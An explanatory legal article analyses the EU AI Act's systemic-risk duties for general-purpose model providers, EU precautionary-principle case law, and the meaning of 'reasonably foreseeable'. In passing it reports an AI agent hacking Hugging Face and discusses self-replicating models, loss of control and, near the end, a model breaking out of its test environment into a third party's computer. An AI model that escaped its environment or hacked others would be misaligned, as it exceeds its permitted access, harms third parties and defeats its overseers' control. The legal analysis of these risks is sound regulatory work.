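# Scientific uncertainty and reasonable foreseeability in the EU AI Act's systemic-risk duties for general-purpose models

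## What must makers of the most capable AI models do under the AI Act?

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of its provisions concern AI systems, meaning finished products such as software that ranks job applicants. Chapter V covers the models those products are built on, and it puts the heaviest duties on the companies that make the most capable ones. Those companies must look for large-scale dangers in their models and reduce them, even if no one has yet been harmed.

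### Which models the law singles out

A general-purpose AI model can competently perform many distinct tasks and be built into many products. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini qualify, but a model that can only read chest X-rays does not. The provider is the company or body that develops such a model, or has somebody else develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act showing the changes the EU adopted in July 2026, contains the current definitions. Under them, a provider can be based anywhere and need not charge for the model, so a Californian company that offers a model in Germany has the same duties as a French one.

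The European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 53* sets baseline duties for every provider. A provider must write technical documentation covering training, testing and evaluation results, and give it to the authorities on request. It must also tell companies that build on the model what the model can and cannot do, have a policy for respecting EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content it used for training. These duties are mostly paperwork, and none of them requires a provider to find out whether its model is dangerous. Providers that publish a model's parameters under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the documentation duties, unless the model carries systemic risk.

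Systemic risk is the Act's term for a large-scale risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. The European Commission's questions and answers add that the term also covers models with an equivalent impact. The legal definition covers "reasonably foreseeable" harms as well as actual ones, so a model can carry systemic risk in the legal sense without ever having hurt anyone. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a model qualifies if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which the law presumes once training has used enough computation, or if the Commission designates it by its own decision.

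### The four duties in Article 55

Providers of these models must do everything that Article 53 requires of ordinary providers. They must also notify the Commission that they have such a model and fulfil four further duties under Article 55(1), which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* reproduces in full. The wording of Article 55(1) is short and general. Most of the practical detail comes from the voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) summarizes in plain terms.

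Article 55 requires providers to evaluate the model using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. They must also carry out adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave or to get past its safeguards. In practice, a company runs the model through benchmarks, hires people to attack it, studies whether it makes a person better at some dangerous task, and records the results.

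They must also "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level". These risks can stem from the model's development, release or use, and the provider must examine their sources too. A company that follows the Code identifies scenarios in which the model could contribute to serious harm, estimates how likely and how severe each would be, and decides before release whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it is not, the company has to add safeguards, restrict the model or hold it back. The word "possible" makes this duty broad, because Article 55 sets no minimum probability below which a provider may stop looking.

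Providers must track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office (the part of the European Commission that supervises these models) without undue delay, along with any corrective measures they are considering. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. In practice, a company needs a way to learn of such incidents and the staff to write them up quickly, because the Code gives it two days when an incident affects critical infrastructure.

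The remaining duty is to secure the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. In practice, the company must keep thieves and unauthorised staff from accessing the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) until it publishes them or retires the model. The duty presumably exists because the company's safeguards can't protect anyone from a copy that lacks them.

### Who supervises the providers

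The Act defines the AI Office as a function of the Commission, not an independent agency, and every reference to the Office in the Act counts legally as a reference to the Commission. The Commission alone supervises and enforces Chapter V, which covers general-purpose models, while national authorities police most AI systems. The recitals (the lawmakers' stated reasons) of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, confirm this exclusive competence. They also say the Commission should give the Office enough permanent staff with technical expertise. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the unit responsible for evaluating models had only 36 staff when enforcement was about to begin.

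Two other bodies, the scientific panel and the European Artificial Intelligence Board (AI Board), have advisory roles. The panel consists of 60 independent experts, who can send the AI Office a "qualified alert", a reasoned warning that a particular model may be dangerous. The AI Board brings together representatives of the member states. When the Commission judges whether a code of practice is good enough, it must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion but does not have to follow it.

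### Which texts bind

Arguments about these duties draw on several kinds of document with different legal force. The articles of the AI Act are binding law in every member state, with no need for national legislation. The recitals, which come before the articles, are not binding by themselves, but courts and regulators use them to interpret the articles, as the legal information site euaiact.com explains in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*. The recitals' legal status matters more than usual here because one of them contains the Act's fullest description of systemic risks.

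Commission guidelines rank lower still. The Commission states in its General FAQ that they are "not legally binding" and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with authority. But the Commission intends to base its enforcement on them, so a provider that departs from them risks enforcement action that would be expensive to contest, even if the Court eventually sided with the provider.

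Thirteen independent experts drew up the Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Only one of its three chapters, Safety and Security, concerns Article 55. Signing is voluntary. According to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, and signatories can expect a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than companies that choose another method.

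Article 55(2) lets providers rely on a code of practice until a harmonised standard is available, meaning a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that meets a harmonised standard gets a "presumption of conformity", which means the authorities start by assuming that it complies, as far as the standard covers the duty in question. A company that follows the Code gets no such presumption. The European Parliament and Council describe codes of practice in recital 41 of the Digital Omnibus as having "limited legal effect". So a signatory that carries out every measure in the Code has good evidence of compliance, but the Commission could still find that it breached Article 55. Signing probably helps a company more in its day-to-day dealings with the AI Office than as a defence in court.

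A provider that does not sign the Code has the same legal duties as one that does. But it must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance", which in effect means building its own case from scratch.

### Who has signed

Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews on 1 August 2025 that some 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code, including Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 full signatories, including those six and Anthropic. It listed Elon Musk's company xAI separately because xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) covered that decision when xAI announced it, and TechInformed reported that the company criticised the rest of the Code for "overreach". xAI now has to prove by other means that it complies with its transparency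 and copyright duties.

Meta refused to sign any part of the Code, arguing that it restricts innovation and that Europe was on the wrong path with AI. TechInformed found no Chinese company on the first list of signatories, and neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek was on the September 2026 list.

The number of signatories is a poor guide to how many companies have Article 55 duties. The Commission says the Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to a small number of providers, and many of the 21 signatories are smaller firms that may never train a model with systemic risk. It matters more which leading developers have accepted the chapter. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all have, and Meta is the notable exception among the American companies.

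### When the duties start

The Act's obligations took effect in stages. According to *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, a copy of the amended timetable, Chapter V, including the four duties of Article 55, applies from 2 August 2025. For the first year, breaching these duties carried no penalties because the article on fines for these providers did not yet apply. The Commission's powers to demand information, inspect models and order corrective action did not yet apply either.

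That year ended on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine is 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On 24 August, the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information, with additional questions about Article 55 for those whose models carry systemic risk, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers in the EU, described the Office's approach before August as very cooperative and took the requests as a sign that it now expects companies to be prepared.

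A provider that placed a model on the market before 2 August 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to bring it into line with the Act. A company therefore gets about two years to comply for a model it released in July 2025, while a model it released a month later had to comply from its first day on the market.

The Digital Omnibus did not suspend or defer any of these duties, as the law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. It left Articles 51 to 55 unchanged but removed the Commission's power to approve codes of practice through an implementing act (a binding measure that the Commission itself adopts).

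### Duties about harms that have mostly not happened

A provider has to evaluate its model, assess and mitigate the risks, and secure the weights even when nothing appears to have gone wrong. The fourth duty, incident reporting, applies only after an incident has occurred.

Most of the harms a maker has to consider have never happened. The European Commission's text of *Recital 110* mentions major accidents, models that lower the barriers to developing chemical or biological weapons, models that make copies of themselves, and chain reactions that could affect an entire city. Cyberattacks are a partial exception. Stan reported that an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, days before the Commission's powers took effect. But that break-in was far less serious than disabling a power grid would be, and several of the other harms have no comparable precedent.

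The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. For most regulated dangers, such as faulty brakes or contaminated food, a company can estimate both from past cases. A provider of an advanced AI model often has no past cases, but it must still assess the risk and decide whether to release the model. The Commission can fine it for doing this badly.

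## What counts as precaution in EU law?

Under the precautionary principle, EU authorities may act against a plausible risk before science has fully established it. Long before anyone regulated AI models, they acted on limited evidence about beef, animal feed and pesticides, and companies took them to court. Those cases produced a fairly detailed account of how much evidence is enough.

### A principle the Treaty names but does not define

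Article 191 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) requires EU environmental policy to be based on the precautionary principle but doesn't define precaution. It also requires the institutions to take account of the available scientific data and of the costs and benefits of acting or not acting.

The main attempt to fill that gap is the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000). Member state governments had asked for clear guidelines in 1999, and the Commission also wanted to stop countries from using precaution to disguise protectionism. The Commission argued that the principle applies to human, animal and plant health as well as the environment. The Communication is guidance and does not change the law, but the EU courts have since adopted much of it.

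The AI Act's articles and recitals do not name the precautionary principle, although a recital of the Code of Practice does. The omission probably matters less than it seems. The EU adopted the Act mainly under Article 114 TFEU, its power to harmonise the single market, and that article requires Commission proposals on health and safety to start from a high level of protection. In *Gowan Comércio Internacional e Serviços Lda v Ministero della Salute* (2010), a dispute over a fungicide, the Court of Justice called precaution an integral part of decision-making on any measure to protect human health. In *Blaise* (C-616/17), which *Fact or Fiction* analyses, the Court tested the EU's pesticide law against the principle and found nothing that made it invalid, though that law, unlike the AI Act, expressly builds on precaution.

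A court could well apply the precautionary principle to a Commission order about a model that might help someone make a pathogen. It is much less clear that a court would apply it to harms to fundamental rights or to society at large, which the AI Act also covers, because the leading cases all concern health or the environment.

### When authorities may act, and how

In the Commission's view, precaution becomes relevant when somebody has identified a potentially harmful effect and scientists have evaluated the available data, but the data are too sparse, inconclusive or imprecise to determine the risk with sufficient certainty.

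The evaluation has four steps. For a pesticide that might harm bees, scientists would identify the harm, work out how severe it is at different doses, estimate how many bees encounter the substance, and combine all this into an estimate of probability and severity. The European Commission wants authorities to attempt all four steps before they act, and to record what the scientists don't know. A lack of proof of cause and effect does not justify inaction. Authorities can act on a minority scientific view if the scientists who hold it are credible. Assessors may also assume the worst where data are missing, but the Commission acknowledged that combining such assumptions exaggerates the real risk.

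Whether to act is then a political decision about how much risk society will accept. An authority may ban a product, fund research, warn the public or do nothing. *The precautionary principle*, a summary on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, mentions stopping a product's distribution and ordering its removal from the market.

An authority that does act has to meet further conditions:

- The measure must be proportionate to the chosen level of protection and must not aim at zero risk.
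- It must treat comparable situations alike, and resemble measures already taken in similar areas where the data are complete.
- The authority must compare the costs and benefits of acting with those of not acting, and give health more weight than economic interests.
- It must review the measure as the science develops. The measure has no fixed expiry date and can stay in force while the data remain inconclusive and the risk seems too high, but research has to continue in the meantime.

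These are the ordinary rules of risk management, and the Commission insisted that they still apply to precautionary measures. Precaution lowers the amount of proof an authority needs about the danger, but it doesn't make a poorly designed or needlessly harsh measure lawful.

### Pfizer and the antibiotic in the feed

The leading case is *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (T-13/99), which the Court of First Instance, now called the General Court, decided in September 2002. It concerned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to feed in very low doses to make animals grow faster on less food. Virginiamycin is a streptogramin, a class of antibiotics that doctors also use against human infections. Since the 1970s, many scientists had claimed that feeding antibiotics to livestock would breed resistant bacteria and that the resistance would pass to people through food, so that the medicines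 would stop working, but nobody had proved the link.

Segnana (2002), in *The Precautionary Principle*, describes how the ban on virginiamycin in feed came about. Denmark acted first, prohibiting it nationally. Its veterinary laboratory admitted there was no acute threat, since Danish doctors did not yet use streptogramins to treat people, but warned that this could change. The Commission then asked its Scientific Committee for Animal Nutrition for an opinion. In July 1998 the committee replied that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark and that the data did not justify Denmark's ban. It also considered a full risk assessment impossible until someone had measured how much resistance passed from livestock to humans.

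About a week later, Denmark submitted the results of an experiment on live rats, which gave new evidence that resistance could transfer. The committee responded only that the study added no new information.

In December 1998, the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, banned virginiamycin anyway. The same regulation banned three other antibiotics as feed additives and left four on the market. The Council described the ban as "an interim protective measure taken as a precaution" and said it could reconsider after further investigations.

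Pfizer, the world's only producer of virginiamycin, asked the court to annul the ban, arguing that the Council had pursued zero risk and put political expediency before science. In 1999 the court's president refused to suspend the ban while the case was pending. According to a press release from the Court of Justice, the president refused because nobody could rule out a transfer of resistance, and its consequences for public health would be very serious.

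Pfizer also lost the main case. The court agreed with the company that no authority may act on "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk", meaning conjecture without scientific verification, and that there had to be some probability of harm. But the Council did not have to prove that the danger was real or how serious it would be. It needed enough scientific indications to conclude that virginiamycin posed a risk, and it could decide for itself how much risk was too much.

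The institutions had considerable evidence to meet this minimum. They relied on three scientific studies for the link between antibiotics in feed and resistance in humans, and they also had the rat experiment. Antibiotic resistance was already a worldwide problem. According to Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002), which reprints the court's press release, the World Health Organization and other specialist bodies had recommended in 1997 and 1998 that farmers stop the practice, immediately or gradually. Pfizer objected that the studies didn't settle the question. The judges answered that the precautionary principle could never serve its purpose if an authority had to wait for the harm to appear.

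The court also rejected Pfizer's arguments that the harm would be minor. Pfizer pointed out that Danish hospitals had treated the relevant infections successfully, that new antibiotics could replace streptogramins, and that the resistant bacteria endangered only people with weak immune systems. The court replied that the institutions had to consider the whole Community, not just Denmark, that resistance is virtually irreversible, and that the institutions could legitimately want to keep as many antibiotics as possible working for the most vulnerable patients. An authority can evidently act on weaker evidence when the damage would be hard to undo.

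The demand for a scientific assessment was stricter, at least formally. The assessment had to be as thorough as the circumstances, including urgency, allowed, and it had to draw on expert advice that met standards of excellence, independence and transparency. An authority should normally consult the competent scientific committee even if no law requires it. It can reject the committee's conclusion, because the committee has no democratic mandate, but it must then give reasons of a scientific level at least equal to the committee's.

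The Council nearly lost on this point. The court held that the committee's brief remark about the rat study did not count as a scientific opinion because it contained no reasoning. The other committee that had examined the study consisted of government representatives and so was not independent. The court nevertheless found exceptional circumstances, because the earlier opinion, the Danish data and Pfizer's own comments had given the institutions enough information to judge the study themselves. Segnana approves of this approach and sees the procedural requirements as a safeguard against abuse. But the safeguard is fairly weak if an authority can skip the consultation and still win by showing that it already knew enough.

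In the parallel case of Alpharma, decided on the same day, the institutions had not asked the committee about bacitracin zinc, another of the banned antibiotics. According to Times Higher Education, the court accepted that they could extrapolate from research on other antibiotics of the same class. An authority may therefore act against a product that nobody has studied individually if it has good evidence about closely related products.

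### How later cases refined the test

*Gowan* (C-77/09) concerned fenarimol, a fungicide that some governments suspected of disrupting the hormone system. The United Kingdom had assessed it for the EU and found its risks acceptable. The Commission first recommended approval for ten years. After several member states objected, it cut the period to seven years and then to 18 months, and excluded most of the crops in fenarimol's main market, including vines and apples. The manufacturer, Gowan, said this amounted to a ban.

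The Court of Justice upheld the restrictions on fenarimol. It required authorities to identify the potential harm and then assess the risk comprehensively, using the most reliable data and the latest research. They may restrict a product when the results remain inconclusive, provided that real harm would be likely if the risk materialised. The Court did not regard the worries about fenarimol as purely hypothetical, because member states had submitted scientific evidence, the Commission had cited studies of hormone disruption, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) had not yet finished its guidelines for testing such effects.

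The Court counted the lack of a settled test method as evidence of uncertainty, which could matter a great deal for AI because methods for testing models are still changing. The Court also rejected Gowan's complaint that the law contained no specific criteria for hormone disruption, because the general words "harmful effects on human or animal health" were enough to cover it.

The Regulatory Review's *European Court of Justice Fails to Scrutinize Precautionary Principle* criticises the judges for accepting the Commission's appeal to precaution without checking the quality of its analysis. The criticism has some force, because the judgment refers to studies of hormone-disrupting substances but does not discuss what they showed about fenarimol.

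*Bayer CropScience* (C-499/18 P), decided in 2021, is clearer about who has to prove what. In 2013 the Commission had restricted three neonicotinoid insecticides because of their risks to bees. Bayer, which made two of them, argued that the Commission had rushed the assessment and should have let the company fill the gaps in the data. The Court of Justice disagreed, holding that an authority cannot be expected to make an exhaustive assessment under scientific uncertainty and need not wait for studies that are still under way.

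The Commission needed "solid and convincing evidence" that raised reasonable doubt about whether the insecticides still met the conditions for approval. Once the Commission had produced that evidence, Bayer had to show that the insecticides still met those conditions. The same standard applied to substances already on the market as to new ones.

This division of the burden of proof depends partly on pesticide law, which requires manufacturers to obtain approval and to show from the outset that they qualify for it. The burden could return to Bayer because Bayer had carried it before. The AI Act has no comparable approval for general-purpose models, so the Commission could not simply reuse this argument in a dispute with a model provider.

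BASF successfully challenged most of the Commission's restrictions on another insecticide, fipronil, which were also imposed over concern for bees. According to the General Court of the European Union's press release *The General Court confirms the validity of the restrictions introduced at EU* (2018), the judges annulled these restrictions because the Commission had not compared the consequences of acting with those of doing nothing. They treated this omission as a breach of the precautionary principle itself. The court upheld the neonicotinoid restrictions on the same day, so whether the Commission had assessed the consequences affected the outcome.

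### Prevention, precaution and the burden of proof

Precaution deals with dangers whose existence or extent is still uncertain, though people often use the word for any rule that applies before an accident. A law that keeps workers from inhaling asbestos is an example of prevention, because scientists know that asbestos causes cancer and the legislator only has to decide how strict to be. Article 191 lists the two principles separately, although the judges in *Pfizer* blurred the distinction by calling the antibiotic ban a "preventive measure".

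The same legal duty can serve both prevention and precaution. A provider that defends its model against a well-documented type of cyberattack is practising prevention. If it also tests whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon, and nobody knows how much the model would help, it is acting under the kind of uncertainty that precaution is meant to address.

The burden of proof is a separate question of who must produce evidence and who loses if it is missing. For medicines, pesticides and food additives, EU law reverses the usual burden by requiring prior authorisation, which keeps a product off the market until the company has shown that it is safe enough. In 2000, the European Commission described this reversal as one way of applying the precautionary principle but refused to make it a general rule.

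A measure can be precautionary without reversing the burden of proof. The Council had to justify its action against virginiamycin with scientific evidence, even if the standard was modest. Nor does a reversed burden always mean there is uncertainty, since a company needs authorisation even for a medicine whose side effects doctors fully understand.

A law can also take a middle position, requiring a company to investigate its product and hand over the results without treating the product as dangerous in the meantime. The company then has to produce the evidence, but the authority may still have to justify a restriction.

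### Five tests for the AI Act

The case law mostly concerns what public authorities may do, whereas Article 55 makes companies carry out the first assessment. Allowing for that difference, five questions can show how closely each part of the regime resembles precaution in EU law.

1. Can the duty attach before harm is shown? If a company or authority has to wait for an incident, the rule is not precautionary.
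2. Are purely hypothetical risks excluded? Public authorities may not restrict a product on conjecture alone. A duty to investigate is less intrusive than a ban, so it could reasonably start from weaker evidence, but there should still be some point at which a company may drop a scenario that has no scientific support.
3. Is a scientific assessment required? It matters who carries it out as well as how thorough it is. A company that assesses its own model may know more about it than anyone else, but it is not independent.
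4. Who bears the burden of proof? The duty to produce evidence and the consequences of missing evidence may fall on different parties, so each needs its own answer.
5. Is the measure proportionate, and is it reviewed as evidence arrives? Someone should compare the costs of acting and not acting, and new findings should be able to loosen a safeguard as well as tighten it.

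## What does "reasonably foreseeable" cover?

Providers must address harms that have not happened yet, but only if those harms are "reasonably foreseeable". The Act doesn't define the phrase, so its meaning has to come from the sentence it appears in and from similar phrases elsewhere in EU law. Much depends on how hard a provider has to look for possible harms.

### The definition, piece by piece

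Article 3(65), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 3*, sets three conditions for a systemic risk. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must have "a significant impact on the Union market", either because of the models' reach or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable" negative effects on people's health and safety, public security, fundamental rights or society at large. It must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, meaning the companies that build on the model and the customers they serve.

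The risk must be "specific" to capabilities at the level of the most advanced models, so a danger that any older model poses just as much, such as writing a crude scam email, seems to fall outside the definition. "Specific" could mean that only advanced models pose the risk, or that they make it markedly worse. The second reading is more plausible, because recital 110 includes bias and disinformation, which weaker models also produce.

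The condition about the Union market is an odd way to describe a pandemic or a threat to democracy, but it probably reflects the Act's legal basis in single-market law. Theodoros Karathanasis criticises this part of the definition in a paper whose abstract appears in the Chair AI Regulation's *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP*. He argues that redundant terms like "high-impact" and "significant impact" can confuse readers about the source of the risk and the extent of its effect on the market.

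A model's reach can presumably stand in for evidence about how large its effects would be, but some harm must still be possible. Read literally, the "or" before "actual" in the definition means that a model with a hundred million European users could meet the impact condition through its reach alone, whether or not anyone foresees harm. But the whole definition describes a kind of risk, and Article 3(2) treats risk as a "combination" of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be, so a popular model that could not hurt anyone poses no risk.

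An effect is foreseeable if somebody can identify it in advance, even if nobody can say how likely it is. A company may foresee that its model could help someone make a pathogen but have no sensible way to quantify the probability. Tech Policy Press' *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act* objects that Article 3(2) comes from legal and actuarial traditions in which people assume they can foresee harms and assign probabilities to them, and that both assumptions hold less well for the most capable models.

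The objection is fair, but Article 3(2) doesn't require a calculation. "Combination" also doesn't have to mean multiplying probability by severity, which would treat a one-in-a-thousand chance of 10,000 deaths the same as ten certain deaths. A provider or regulator could give more weight to the possible 10,000 deaths and still follow the definition.

The phrase "actual or reasonably foreseeable" qualifies the negative effects, so only the effect has to be foreseeable, not the exact route to it. This helps the Commission more than it helps providers. A provider that can foresee hackers using its model against hospitals can't excuse itself by saying it didn't know which hospital they would attack or which software flaw they would use.

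The European Commission's text of recital 110 uses "reasonably foreseeable" twice, each time preceded by "any", and then lists dangers that international approaches have "so far identified". Besides the weapons and self-copying already mentioned, the list includes deliberate misuse, loss of control over a model, offensive hacking, and models that control physical systems. "So far" leaves room for additions. A recital is not binding, but a company would struggle to argue that a harm lawmakers described in 2024 was unforeseeable.

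### "Possible" risks in Article 55

Article 55(1)(b), in the copy on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to assess and mitigate "possible systemic risks". The Act's definition of systemic risk already contains the foreseeability limit, so "possible" must either add something to it or be redundant.

On a narrow reading, the word "possible" is redundant. The provider deals only with effects that are actual or reasonably foreseeable, and "possible" just acknowledges that the provider does not yet know which of them its model could cause. On a wide reading, the provider must deal with anything that might conceivably become a systemic risk, foreseeable or not. The wide reading would make the limit in Article 3(65) pointless. If the Commission tried to order safeguards on that basis, the order would also conflict with the EU courts' rule against acting on purely hypothetical risks.

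A compromise is to require providers to investigate any "possible" risk but to put safeguards in place only for those that are "reasonably foreseeable". Suppose a researcher suggests that thousands of copies of a model, all trading electricity for different customers, could push up prices across Europe. Nobody has tested the idea. On the narrow reading, the provider can dismiss the harm as too far-fetched without investigating it. On the wide reading, it needs safeguards right away. On the compromise reading, it must investigate the idea and needs safeguards only if it finds evidence to support it.

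One weakness of the compromise is that "assess" and "mitigate" share one object in the text, so strictly both verbs cover the same risks. It is still the best of the three because it gives both expressions some effect and doesn't require a company to know the result of an assessment before starting it.

### Similar phrases in other rules

The closest parallel is Article 9 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to identify "the known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" of using the system for its intended purpose. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), an analysis of the draft Act, proposed that a risk is known if the harm has occurred before or is certain to occur, and foreseeable if the harm has not yet occurred but people can already identify it. Lawmakers later added "reasonably" to the draft's "foreseeable",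 presumably so that companies would not have to consider far-fetched scenarios.

Foreseeing risks is harder for model providers under Article 55 than for providers under Article 9. The maker of a hiring tool knows its purpose and can picture what might go wrong in a personnel department, but a general-purpose model has no single purpose to start from. Article 9 excludes risks that the provider cannot reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. Article 55 has no such exception, so a model provider must assess even risks it does not know how to reduce.

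Article 9 separately requires providers to evaluate "other risks possibly arising", based on data they collect once the system is in use. Here "possibly" covers risks beyond those the provider identified at the start. This modestly supports reading "possible" in Article 55 as wider than "reasonably foreseeable".

Article 3(13) defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as using an AI system against its intended purpose in a way that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Recital 65 narrows this to "readily predictable human behaviour". That covers a nurse who trusts a diagnostic tool too much, but arguably not a terrorist group that spends months coaxing a model into helping with a nerve agent, at least in the everyday sense of the words. But Article 3(13) concerns AI systems, and recital 110 expressly includes intentional misuse of models,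 so a model provider can't use recital 65 to ignore determined attackers.

The European Parliament and Council used the phrase again in July 2026, when they banned AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent. If a system was not built for that purpose, the ban applies only if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that needs no significant technical modification, and the system lacks adequate safeguards. "Reproducible" suggests that someone can get the same result again in a test. Because they added that word for the ban, "reasonably foreseeable" on its own probably requires less, so a provider may have to assess a harm that nobody can yet reliably reproduce.

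The EU's Digital Services Act, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2022), uses a phrase that is broader still, at least on paper. Article 34 requires the largest platforms and search engines to "diligently identify, analyse and assess" systemic risks, including "actual or foreseeable negative effects" on fundamental rights. It omits "reasonably" and adds "diligently", which is a standard of effort. Providers must repeat the assessment at least once a year and before they launch any feature likely to have a critical impact on the risks.

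In practice, the European Board for Digital Services, where the national regulators meet, confined its first report on these risks to harms that had already occurred. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) criticises the Board for narrowing a framework that lawmakers meant to be anticipatory. Past harms are much easier to document than future ones, so the AI Office could easily do the same, and the word "foreseeable" would not prevent it.

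### Whose knowledge counts, and when

None of these provisions settles whether foreseeability depends on what the company knew or on what somebody better informed would have known. The clearest answer in EU law comes from product liability law, which governs when a manufacturer must compensate people its product has injured.

Under a 1985 directive, an injured person did not have to show that the manufacturer was at fault. But the manufacturer could escape liability by proving that, when it put the product into circulation, scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. In the United Kingdom's national law, this defence depended on what a producer of similar goods "might be expected to have discovered". The Commission sued, arguing that the British wording turned strict liability into liability for negligence.

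The European Court of Justice ruled against the Commission in *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997) because the Commission had not shown that British courts would misapply the wording, but the Court also explained how the defence works. The test is objective and includes the most advanced knowledge available, whatever the usual practice in the industry. The law presumes that the manufacturer had this knowledge. The only limit is that the knowledge must have been accessible at the time, and the Court left national courts to decide what "accessible" means.

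If this test were applied to AI, a published university paper on how to defeat a model's safeguards would count against every provider, even if no company had changed its practice in response. One company's confidential test results would not count against its rivals, because they could not have read them.

The European Parliament and Council's new product liability law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. "Reasonably foreseeable use" is one factor in deciding whether a product is defective. The law keeps the defence based on the state of knowledge, but what counts can now include knowledge from the whole period in which the product was under the manufacturer's control, not only what people knew on the day of release. A manufacturer that can still send out updates remains in control, so a company that runs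 its model on its own servers would have to keep up with new research.

Courts can't simply copy this test into Article 55. Liability cases decide who should pay after someone has been injured, whereas Article 55 sets out what a company must do before anyone is hurt. "Reasonably" also suggests a less demanding standard than all accessible knowledge in the world. Still, an objective standard makes much more sense than a subjective one. The company has to foresee the risks, but the Commission should judge it by what a competent expert with access to the published research and the model would have foreseen.

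Article 55 covers risks from a model's development, release and use, and recital 110 adds that they can arise throughout its lifecycle, so the provider has to keep its knowledge current for that whole period. But foreseeability should be judged by what people could have known when the provider made each decision, since it would be unfair to judge a 2025 decision by research published in 2026.

### Can a company benefit from not looking?

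A company can foresee more of its model's risks if it tests the model more thoroughly. Of two providers with equally capable models, one might hire biologists for two months and find that its model gives useful help with a dangerous virus, while the other runs no biology tests. If foreseeability depended on what each company knew, the company that ran the tests would have to add expensive safeguards, and the other could release its model as it is.

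*Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* warned in 2022 that the Act would fail to protect health, safety and fundamental rights if providers could cause significant harm and then excuse themselves by calling the risk unforeseeable.

An objective standard solves part of the problem. A careless provider can't claim that the general danger is a new idea, because recital 110 and the scientific literature describe it. But the provider can't learn from the literature what its own unreleased model can do. Usually nobody outside the company has had access to the model before release, and that knowledge doesn't exist until somebody runs the tests.

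The duty to evaluate models in Article 55(1)(a) fills most of this gap, because the testing must aim at identifying and mitigating systemic risks. A careless provider that fails to test breaches that duty, and nobody has to prove that the harm was foreseeable. Staying ignorant doesn't exempt the provider either, because Article 55 applies based on the model's capabilities. The European Commission describes model evaluations as one way providers assess systemic risks, which implies that passing a set of benchmarks may not be enough.

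Some of the gap remains because evaluations have to follow "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and for some harms there may be no such protocol. A provider could run every accepted test and learn nothing about whether its model slowly degrades public debate. Adversarial testing is more open-ended, but testers still need some idea of what they are looking for. Few organisations can test the most advanced models, so the companies under the duty have considerable influence over what counts as the state of the art.

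Article 55 also doesn't specify how much effort a provider must put into testing. A provider that spends three days on a test instead of three months will find fewer risks and have fewer to mitigate. The duty to test weakens the incentive to avoid finding risks but doesn't remove it, and superficial testing is harder to spot than no testing.

It makes sense to expect more effort when the potential harm is worse. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* similarly proposes calibrating the Act's requirements on matters such as human oversight and cybersecurity to the severity and uncertainty of the risks. On that approach, three days of effort might be enough for a risk of embarrassing errors but not for a risk of mass casualties.

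### Three harms put through the definition

Hackers are well documented using models to find and exploit flaws in software. Foreseeability is no obstacle to treating this misuse as a systemic risk, because the effects are actual and recital 110 names them. A provider that disagreed would have to rely on other parts of the definition. It could argue that an older model would have helped the hackers just as much, so the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities. That argument might work for routine phishing emails, but it would be weak for a model that finds flaws which weaker models and most human experts miss. The other conditions are easy to meet, since one model can serve thousands of applications and an attack on widely used software can spread across the EU in hours.

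A model that acts outside its test environment is a harder case. When Article 55 began to apply in August 2025, this danger was already foreseeable, even if no model had ever broken out of a test and into a third party's computer, because Recital 110 mentioned loss of control, offensive hacking, and the model's autonomy and access to tools. The definition concerns effects, so a provider need not have foreseen the precise route, such as a faulty set-up that left the model connected to the internet.

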